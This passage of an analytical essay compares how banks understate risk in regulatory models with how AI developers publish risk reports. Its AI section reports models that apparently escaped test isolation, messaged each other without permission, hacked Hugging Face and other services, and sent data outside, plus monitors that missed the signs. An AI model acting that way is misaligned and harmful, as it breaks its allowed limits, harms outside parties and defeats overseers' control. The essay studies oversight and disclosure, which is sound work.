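Supervisors had approved all of these models. They checked hundreds of models one at a time, and each had too few defaults to prove an error quickly. They also didn't see the interest rates on the loans.

### Different banks, the same loan

Several banks often share a large loan to one company, which is called a syndicated loan. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses confidential American supervisory data containing 15 large banks' default estimates for 14,870 of these loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan and quarter, it compares each bank's estimate with the median of all the reported estimates.

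Some banks' estimates were consistently high and others' consistently low. One bank averaged 25% below the median and another 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Each percentage point less in a bank's capital ratio (capital divided by risk-weighted assets) went with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower relative to its peers', a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the gap in estimates between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

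Low risk estimates are unlikely to cause low capital ratios, because they make a bank's ratio look higher. Plosser and Santos also argue that incompetence would make estimates inaccurate but not consistently low. That argument is weaker, since sincere errors can also lean in one direction, as they may have at NASA. A bolder bank might choose both to operate with less capital and to be more optimistic about borrowers. To test this, Plosser and Santos followed the same banks over time and found that a bank's estimates still fell relative to its peers' when its capital ratio fell.

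Plosser and Santos also looked at interest rates, as Behn and colleagues had. At banks with less capital, the default estimates explained less of the variation in loan rates, which suggests that those banks priced their loans using information missing from the reports. Only eight banks had enough loans for this test. The published version of the study, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reaches the same conclusions about capital and prices.

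The comparison shows which banks' estimates were low relative to the others', but not which were right. If all 15 had underestimated a risk equally, the study would have missed it. Some of the banks were also in a trial period when their estimates did not yet set their capital, although they had reason to prepare models that would benefit them later. The bias may not be widespread. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large American banks gave very different default estimates for the same loans, but that only a few were systematically high or low.

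### Larger gains, larger understatements

The three studies cover different banks and risks and use different benchmarks, but in all of them the banks with the least capital gave the most optimistic figures. These banks gain most from a low estimate, because raising money from shareholders is hardest for a bank that has just lost money. The size of the potential saving also mattered. The link between capital and breaches was strongest at banks where trading was a large part of the business. In Germany, banks that depended more on interest income gave lower risk estimates for the same borrower.

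The studies disagree about which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the greatest understatement for the safest borrowers, where a small change in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that banks with little capital understated risk most for risky borrowers. They attribute this to the same formula, reasoning that a risky loan needs a larger change to produce the same saving. Because the formula can be used to explain both patterns, neither pattern gives that explanation much support. Some of the disagreement comes from measurement, since the German comparison is mainly in proportions and the American one is in percentage points.

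Plosser and Santos also found less bias for companies with publicly traded shares, which outsiders know more about. A bank has more room to choose which information to use when it assesses a private company. Begley and colleagues found signs of similar discretion in trading. A bank should raise its loss limit when markets have been volatile, but limits responded less to past volatility at banks with little capital, though the statistical evidence for this was modest. Each of these choices can be defensible, so a bank's reports can understate risk even if no one enters a number they know to be false.

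### Independent risk officers

Banks employ risk managers to measure and restrain the risks that other employees take, but risk managers with little standing may be easy to overrule. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The first version of the study (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) used hand-collected data on the 74 largest listed holding companies.

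Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses, and higher profits and share returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, companies that scored higher in one year also tended to have less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

These measures show how much risk the companies took and how they fared, but not whether their risk reports were accurate. A powerful risk officer might stop a dangerous trade without changing any published estimate. Cautious owners might also choose both a strong risk officer and a safer business, so the better results might be due to the owners' caution rather than the officer. When Begley and colleagues controlled for risk-management expertise, using a measure modeled on this index, low capital still predicted more breaches. Differences in expertise therefore do not seem to explain the understatement,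 but that test does not show whether strong risk officers reduce it.

### Penalties for too many breaches

Supervisors call this counting of breaches back-testing, and they also use it to set a bank's penalty. A bank in the green zone multiplies its ten-day loss limit by 3 to find its required capital. The multiplier rises through the amber zone and reaches 4 at ten breaches. A bank in the amber zone must also show that its model is sound, and one in the red zone can lose permission to use its model.

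The multiplier alone is a weak deterrent. The bank that reports a limit of $80 million instead of $100 million needs $759 million of capital until its breaches raise the multiplier. At the maximum multiplier it would need $1,012 million, only 7% more than the $949 million it would have needed had it reported honestly. A bank that understated its limit by more than a quarter would need less capital than an honest bank even at the maximum multiplier, so only the threat of losing permission to use its own model could make the understatement unprofitable.

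The penalty is weaker still because it comes after the bank has benefited. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a limit that is 20% too low covers about 97% of days, and the bank would probably have at least five breaches within a year. But the bank saves capital immediately, and one that is desperate for capital may accept a higher requirement later, when it expects to have recovered. Begley and colleagues suggest making the penalty depend on how short of capital the bank and the whole industry were when the breaches occurred. They also suggest comparing each bank's breaches with those of other banks in the same quarter, to separate understatement from a market shock that no bank's model predicted.

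The threat of entering the amber zone may still make banks more cautious in ordinary times. Before the crisis, the banks averaged 0.09 breaches per quarter, far fewer than accurate limits would have produced. Begley and colleagues think this may be partly because banks wanted to stay in the green zone. Calm markets may also have contributed. Sizova, who also finds underreporting in a larger set of bank data, models how a regulator could set capital requirements and penalties together so that reporting honestly is in banks' interest.

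### A floor under banks' own estimates

Many loan models cannot be tested every year in the same way because defaults are too rare, and Plosser and Santos noted that American banks faced no specified penalty for a poor model. The Basel Committee's final Basel III reforms, agreed in 2017, instead limit what a bank can gain from a low estimate. JD Supra's *Prudential Regulation in 2026* explains that the reforms set minimum values for some estimates and bar banks from using their own models for certain risks, including operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and system failures.

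Regulators also introduced a stricter output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method would give. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Its minimum capital at 8% is then €5.8 billion instead of €4.8 billion, and lowering its estimates further would not reduce that requirement.

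The floor reduces the reward for understatement without making any estimate more accurate. A bank whose honest figure is €90 billion can still save capital by reporting €75 billion. The floor also requires banks with very safe assets to hold capital as if those assets were riskier, which brings back some of the crudeness that led regulators to allow models.

Countries were due to adopt the reforms by January 2022 but have moved at different speeds. The United Kingdom published its final rules in January 2026, to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). British banks may keep their existing trading models until 2028 to allow time to align the rules with American ones.

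Large American banks have had to calculate their capital requirements with both the standard method and their own models, then meet the more demanding result, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. A low estimate from a bank's own model therefore cannot take its requirement below the standard one. In March 2026, American regulators proposed replacing the two calculations with one. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* reports that the proposal would end the use of banks' own models for loans and operational risk.

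Under the US proposal, banks could still use their own models for trading. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the 72.5% floor would not apply to those models, unlike in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that the proposal prompted calls in the EU for similar treatment. Without the floor, American supervisors would depend more on back-testing to keep trading estimates accurate, and back-testing penalties are least likely to deter a bank that is already short of capital.

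## What AI developers report about their risks, and how it compares with events

Researchers could check banks' estimates against thousands of loans and trading days, but they have far less evidence for checking AI developers' risk assessments. Most of the developers' safety documents date from 2023 or later, and the catastrophes they mainly address have not happened. Outsiders can compare the documents with smaller events, such as security incidents and safeguards that turned out to be switched off, and with the developers' own later corrections.

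### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. It usually names abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, such as the ability to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much severe risk its models pose in total.

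A framework consists mostly of promises about what a developer will do, while system cards and risk reports describe the current situation and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. Risk reports make the strongest claims because they have to draw a conclusion about danger from test results.

The risk report is also the newest type. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025 as practice for risk reports that the company's framework might later require. It covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The report puts the risk that such a model would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible."

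### Anthropic's rules for its own reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added regular risk reports to its framework in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, calls for a report every three to six months. Each report must cover every model that Anthropic offers to the public, and any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

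The reports deal with at least four dangers. Models might help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons, or help well-funded teams develop new ones. Misaligned models might sabotage important work, and models that automate research might speed it up enough to threaten international security. A report must include:

- the evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves, including test results
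- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- Anthropic's view of the risk that remains from each danger, and whether its models have crossed the policy's thresholds
- an overall assessment, with Anthropic's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks
- notable cases where its safeguards differed from the previous report's description, and any safety goals it missed

The duty to look back is probably the most useful of these for accuracy, because it requires the company to compare its last report with what happened.

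Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and other employees comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. After that, the report goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Anthropic needs their approval only if its case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. Otherwise, two insiders, the chief executive and the officer, have the final say. The policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances.

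Anthropic may cut passages from the public version to comply with the law, keep trade secrets, or protect public safety or someone's privacy, and its policy allows cuts for other reasons too. It must disclose that each cut exists, and it aims to explain each one briefly. At least 200 employees must receive the full text so that they can object if the cuts hide something important. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the full text. They now get a version with minimal cuts, which leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading omission. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

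### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of danger, "high" and "critical," for each risk it tracks. In the April 2025 version, the tracked risks were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A group of employees reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI publishes its findings mainly in the system cards released with its models, so a model it never releases may get no public assessment.

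Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels," meaning abilities that could cause severe harm without safeguards. In September 2025 the company added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and expanded its coverage of models that might resist human control. In November 2025 it published a separate report applying the framework to Gemini 3 Pro. This is close to a risk report, but it covers only one model, whereas Anthropic tries to assess the combined risk from all of its models.

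### Duties to publish, and the White House accord

These documents were voluntary at first, but some are now compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers the models they use internally (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). With each new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

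New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the regulator may see much more than the public. All of these laws give outsiders or officials something to check, but they leave the assessment to the developer.

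Federal action in the United States has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, but neither deadline is for publishing a risk assessment. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the accord also favors something like embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access similar to an employee's.

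### Grades for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the AI safety organization SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

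| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best developer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance had the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. Its criteria cover who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audits, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and openness. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and only three other developers scored above zero. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could improve faster in governance than in risk analysis, because they can copy governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analyzing AI risks do not exist yet.

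Most developers also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. This may matter more for the accuracy of later reports than the governance scores do, because a company that checks only a fixed list of dangers will produce an incomplete report even if it is honest.

The grades measure developers' written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these may not match what a company does, that they scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and that the scoring involved judgment. Their benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by one of them, so a different group might have weighted the criteria differently. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

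Even a perfect governance score would not show that a developer's risk estimates were right. WorldCom's board met many of the formal standards of its day while the company reported false figures. Testing whether developers with better frameworks report more accurately would require comparing their scores with the errors in their reports, and too few errors are known. Anthropic has the highest score and has also published the clearest correction of a risk rating, which could mean that its reports contain more errors or that it looks harder for them.

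### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Apparently looking for answers to the test, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human had told them to do this. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the attack, and the released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

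OpenAI had warned about parts of this danger. Its 2025 framework tracked cyberattacks as a risk and listed models that undermine safeguards as a subject for research, without setting a danger level for the latter. On July 20, the day before it announced its role in the attack, OpenAI disclosed alignment problems with a model it was using internally, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. But the framework only named these dangers and did not attempt the much harder task of estimating how likely they were.

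By then the company had been getting signs of trouble for about two months. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June 27 alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An AI agent in training first leaves a message for others without permission | |
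| Late May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which they were allowed to do | |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call let the test continue | |
| July 5 | The security team investigates an outage caused by the agents and closes some gaps, after which tests resume | |
| July 10–12 | The models break into Hugging Face | |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face reports an attack by an AI agent |
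| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the attack | |
| July 21 | | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| August 26 | | OpenAI publishes a technical report, including the early signs |

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' messages or grasp their significance, although another team had seen some in May. Had those leaders written a risk report that week, they could have sincerely rated the danger as lower than the company's own evidence justified. NASA's official risk figure for the shuttle similarly left out its engineers' views. However, two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the incident, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

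OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have caught the problem. They read the models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but OpenAI did not use them in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. The estimate may benefit from hindsight, because while investigating the incident OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behavior.

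### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Hugging Face had announced the attack without knowing who was responsible. It had also reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) gave its first account, which it called preliminary. OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated" but also explained how the models had gotten out of it. It called the main model "pre-release."

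On July 28 OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that its models had gotten into four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. Fortune (2026) contrasted this seven-bullet-point update with the 23-page account Hugging Face published at about the same time. OpenAI had contributed to that account and promised a fuller one of its own.

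OpenAI published a fuller account on August 26, alongside a separate report by two outside research groups, and disclosed what its staff had seen in May and June. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," while it wrote in a blog post that day that they "should have."

On September 7, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another incident that OpenAI had not promptly made public. By September 26, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity by its models, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some agents had also sent training and test data to outside services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first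 understood the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

Each of these disclosures made the problem look larger than the one before. That doesn't prove that OpenAI was holding back, since investigations naturally find more over time, and the September count included lesser problems such as unwanted posts on websites. In July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, and in September that was still its view, but the only evidence both times was its own review. The delay in disclosing the May and June signs is harder to explain by slow discovery, because some employees had seen those signs when they occurred.

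### Ratings that Anthropic revised

Anthropic published its first full risk report in February 2026 and a second in August that corrected the first. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop the company's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test them. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records of what they would have flagged.

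The February report did not cover those platforms, so it would have been incomplete even if its description of the filters had been correct everywhere else. Anthropic originally wrote that the risk from its models in February was "very low" and now says it was "low."

The correction reflects what could have happened more than what did. One of Anthropic's models searched the contractors' messages and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety tests. Employees read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That finding depends on the model having flagged the right conversations. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us." Few companies write that about their own safeguards, and it is a reason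 both to raise any risk estimate and to widen the range around it.

The August report also rated the risk from misaligned models in important settings as "low," up from "very low." Anthropic attributed the increase to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low." Axios reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic said its earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, until the company began searching its test records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Also in April, Anthropic wrote in a risk review of Mythos Preview, a highly capable model, that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models."

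Anthropic asked one of its Claude models to compare a draft of the August report's section on misalignment with internal messages and documents. The model found the section largely faithful, but one part more reassuring than the records justified. It also criticized Anthropic for cutting an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not restore the incident. The review was hardly independent, as the model itself noted, but it gave readers a specific reason to doubt the public version.

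Anthropic's earliest public corrections were smaller. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Testing late doesn't necessarily bias the result, but weak testing makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Anthropic thought these lapses had a minimal effect on risk.

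### Thresholds that moved

Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold depends partly on how the developer defines it. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to be a model that could "significantly help" the people making them. In May 2026 Anthropic changed it to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report concluded that Anthropic's models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Both conclusions may be correct, and the new definition may measure the danger better. But a reader who checked only whether the company had crossed its threshold would not have learned that the answer might have been different under the old wording.

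The threshold for automated AI research is harder to apply. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI contributed to the research. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Twice that pace means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July Anthropic specified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools.

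In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On November 10 it told investors that it had met this threshold, based on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. In the system card for its Mythos 5.2 model, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress. An earlier filing had warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. That forecast proved right, but only by the company's own later judgment.

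### Too few reports to test

The record is very thin. Anthropic had published only two full risk reports by August 2026, along with a few narrower ones. METR (2026), an outside organization that evaluates AI models, did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

The ratings are difficult to score, even in principle. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides its case on misalignment into eight main claims, which lets critics challenge a particular step. But many of the claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely," and nobody can test the calibration of such phrases unless each stands for a range of probabilities. Even numerical estimates would take a long time to test. As with the chemical plant's estimate, the absence of a catastrophe between the February and August reports provides almost no evidence about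 whether the yearly chance is 0.1% or 1%.

The known errors are also a poor sample of all errors, because they include only those that companies found and disclosed. Anthropic found the gap in its filters itself, but it found its models' hacking incidents only after another company's announcement prompted it to search. Researchers who count restatements face the same difficulty, since a company that never looks for errors won't find any to correct. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards when the August report came out.

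## Independent directors

Anthropic's policy usually gives two insiders the final say over its risk reports, but a company's board can overrule or dismiss such insiders. Many governance reforms therefore try to fill boards with independent directors, hoping these directors will insist on reporting bad news.

### Ties that the formal test misses

Stock exchanges judge a director's independence by employment, financial and family ties to the company. Under audit committee rules adopted in December 1999, directors did not count as independent if they worked for the company, had worked there in the past three years, or were close relatives of an executive, as Klein (2000) explains in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*. Nasdaq also ruled out anyone the company paid more than $60,000 for work other than serving as a director. Researchers call an outsider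 with this kind of tie, such as the company's lawyer, a "gray director."

A director can pass the test for independence and still be an old friend of the chief executive, or feel grateful to them for a well-paid seat. Even a director without these loyalties may know only what managers choose to present. WorldCom's outside directors deferred to Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, and heard little beyond the presentations at board meetings.

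Enron's failure is harder to blame on a lack of independent directors. Most of its directors came from outside the company, and the head of its audit committee was an accounting scholar who had run Stanford's business school. They still approved the chief financial officer's partnerships. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the board in 2002 criticized Enron's consulting fees to some directors and its donations to institutions connected with others. Stricter independence rules would have caught some of those ties. But the directors' main failure was not finding out whether anyone applied the controls on the partnerships, though they had the formal power to ask and enough information to know that they should.

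### Companies with more outsiders

Companies caught in accounting fraud have tended to have fewer outsiders on their boards. Beasley (1996), in *An empirical analysis of the relation between the board of director composition*, compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 matched companies that had no known fraud. Outsiders made up a significantly larger share of the board at the companies without fraud. Those companies had higher percentages of both fully independent directors and "gray" directors, who are outsiders with ties to the company, so a stricter definition of independence did not change the result. Fraud was also less likely where the outside directors had served longer and sat on fewer other boards, which would make sense if directors need time to learn how a company works. Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma (2004), in *Board Composition and Corporate Fraud*, studied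 American cases from 1978 to 2001 and also found less fraud at companies with more independent directors.

Both studies were limited to frauds that were discovered. If independent boards expose a larger share of the fraud that occurs, these comparisons understate how much fraud such boards prevent.

Klein used abnormal accruals, which can be measured whether or not anyone gets caught. The 2000 draft covered 687 large American companies and found no significant link between the independence of the whole board and the size of abnormal accruals. The published version, Klein (2002), found smaller abnormal accruals at companies with more independent boards. Because the link appears in only one version, it probably depends on how Klein set up the analysis. Abnormal accruals are also a poor measure of dishonesty, as the tests on known frauds showed.

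The draft did find larger abnormal accruals where the chief executive sat on the committee that set executives' pay. Klein suggested that a board that allows this may be too friendly with its chief executive, or that a chief executive who can influence the pay formula may have more to gain from inflating profits.

These findings are all correlations, and companies choose their own boards. A chief executive who plans to inflate profits has a reason to avoid inquisitive outsiders, while an honest one may welcome them. Honest companies would then have more independent boards even if the directors had no effect on reporting. Outsiders may also refuse to join a company whose business they cannot follow, in which case clear reporting leads to an independent board. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest reading many of the results as evidence of both how companies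 select directors and what those directors then do.

### A rule that forced boards to change

A better test came when the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq forced some companies to change their boards. Rules approved in November 2003 required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, generally by the end of October 2004. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, compared companies that had fallen short of this standard in 2000 with companies that already met it. By 2004, the average share of independent directors had risen from 40% to 58% in the first group, but only from 72% to 74% in the second.

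Companies could choose to go beyond the minimum, so the researchers based their estimates on the smallest change that would satisfy the rule. A board of five with two independent directors needs one more, which is 20% of the board. A board of twenty with eight needs three more, or 15%. This minimum change depends on the board a company had in 2000, before anyone expected the rule, and not on what its managers decided afterward.

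Their main measure of openness comes from share trading. Dealers sell a share for slightly more than they pay for it, and part of that gap protects them against customers who know more about the company. That part should shrink when managers make more information public. The researchers estimate that the average increase in independent directors, 18 percentage points, reduced it by about 6%. Companies with more independent directors also forecast their own profits more often, and more analysts followed them.

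Armstrong and colleagues found no significant effect on the measure closest to accuracy, which was how well each company's accruals matched its cash flows in the surrounding years. This measure had done better than most at identifying known frauds. The researchers compared only one year before the change with one year after it, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the evidence that independent directors make companies publish more is much stronger than the evidence that they make the published figures more accurate.

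Congress and the exchanges changed many other rules in the same years, and any of these might have made companies more open. To check, the researchers paired 328 companies that were exempt from the independent-majority rule because they had a controlling shareholder with similar companies that had to comply. The exempt companies still had to follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The dealers' protection against better-informed customers shrank significantly more at the companies that had to comply, and their following among analysts grew more. The differences in the other measures, including profit forecasts, were in the same direction but could be due to chance.

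A company can reach a majority by adding outsiders or by removing insiders. The trading measure improved significantly more at companies that enlarged their boards. Managers may publish more to recruit and brief new directors, who lack information that sitting directors already have. At companies that changed their boards late, some measures of openness improved before the new directors arrived, which fits that explanation. But companies chose how and when to comply, so this part of the evidence has the same weakness as the older correlations.

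### A tougher board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) uses a mathematical model to show that a more independent board could know less, because outside directors depend on managers for information.

In the model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive, who learns something about the company's options and decides whether to tell the board. Sharing this information gets the chief executive better advice, but it also makes the board better able to impose its own choice of project, which the chief executive wants to avoid. Sharing it with an independent board is riskier because such a board monitors more intensively.

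Suppose a chief executive values good advice at 2 points and keeping control of a decision at 10. If sharing information with a friendly board raises the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 1 point, so the chief executive shares it. If sharing it with a tough board raises the chance by 30 percentage points, the expected loss is 3 points, so the chief executive withholds it. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board. Adams and Ferreira assume that directors cannot effectively punish a chief executive for withholding information, because people who spend little time at a company may not know what to ask for.

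Adams and Ferreira propose having different people advise and monitor the chief executive, who can then speak freely to advisers with no power to interfere. Several European countries have a separate supervisory board, and American audit committees do some of the same work. Separating the jobs helps less with risk reports than with strategy, because the advisers would hear the bad news but the directors who check the report would still need to learn it from someone other than the chief executive.

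When companies were forced to change their boards in 2003, those whose boards became more independent disclosed more on average, which is evidence against the model's most pessimistic prediction. Armstrong and colleagues argue that directors value public disclosures partly because scrutiny by auditors, regulators and analysts makes them more credible than a private briefing. But their results concern information that reached investors. A chief executive could publish more profit forecasts while telling the board less about a problem that nobody outside the company knew to look for.

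In *When are outside directors effective?* (2010), Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas studied companies that had to add outside directors under the same wave of reforms. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where this was difficult. In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues explained that poorly informed directors may push a company in unprofitable directions.

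Independent directors may affect a company's performance and the accuracy of its reports differently, because a director who gives bad advice on strategy could still ask a useful question about a report. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in openness, using an index of features such as a company's size, age and research spending to measure how hard information was to obtain. They found only modest signs that independent directors had less effect on openness when information was harder to obtain.

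AI developers are probably among the hardest companies for an outsider to understand. They are young and spend heavily on research, and much of the evidence about their risks consists of test records that few people can interpret. Some of OpenAI's own leaders missed the early signs of the Hugging Face attack, and a director who attends a few meetings a year would have been even less likely to notice them. A company can make it easier for directors to learn about its risks, for example by letting them question its safety researchers without a manager in the room. Without such changes, a more independent board may do little to make the company's risk reports more accurate.

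### Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive

Directors who joined the board before the current chief executive took over are less likely to feel that they owe him or her their seats. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) call directors who joined afterward "co-opted". If a board of ten has eight independent directors, six of whom joined under the current chief executive, it is 80% independent by the usual measure, but only 20% of its directors are both independent and not co-opted.

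The second figure, the co-opted share of the board, better explains how well boards monitor. When this share was larger, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results. Their pay was also higher but not correspondingly more dependent on results, and their companies invested more. Coles and colleagues conclude that not all independent directors are effective monitors.

These measure how a board treats its chief executive and spends money, not whether its reports are accurate. Armstrong and colleagues provide the nearest evidence on reporting. When the exchanges forced companies to add independent directors, profit forecasts became more precise mainly at companies where fewer of the existing independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. The study's other measures of openness showed no such difference.

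A protective board may also have advantages. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* presents evidence that such boards encourage innovation, because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. The same job security might make it easier for managers to admit that a product is dangerous, although that is speculation.

The date a director joined is also only a rough guide to who chose them. At a company still run by its founder, every director joined under the current chief executive. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding, so by this measure its whole board is co-opted, yet he has no formal power to choose most of its directors.

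### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of shares. The details in the table come from the prospectus and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

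| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
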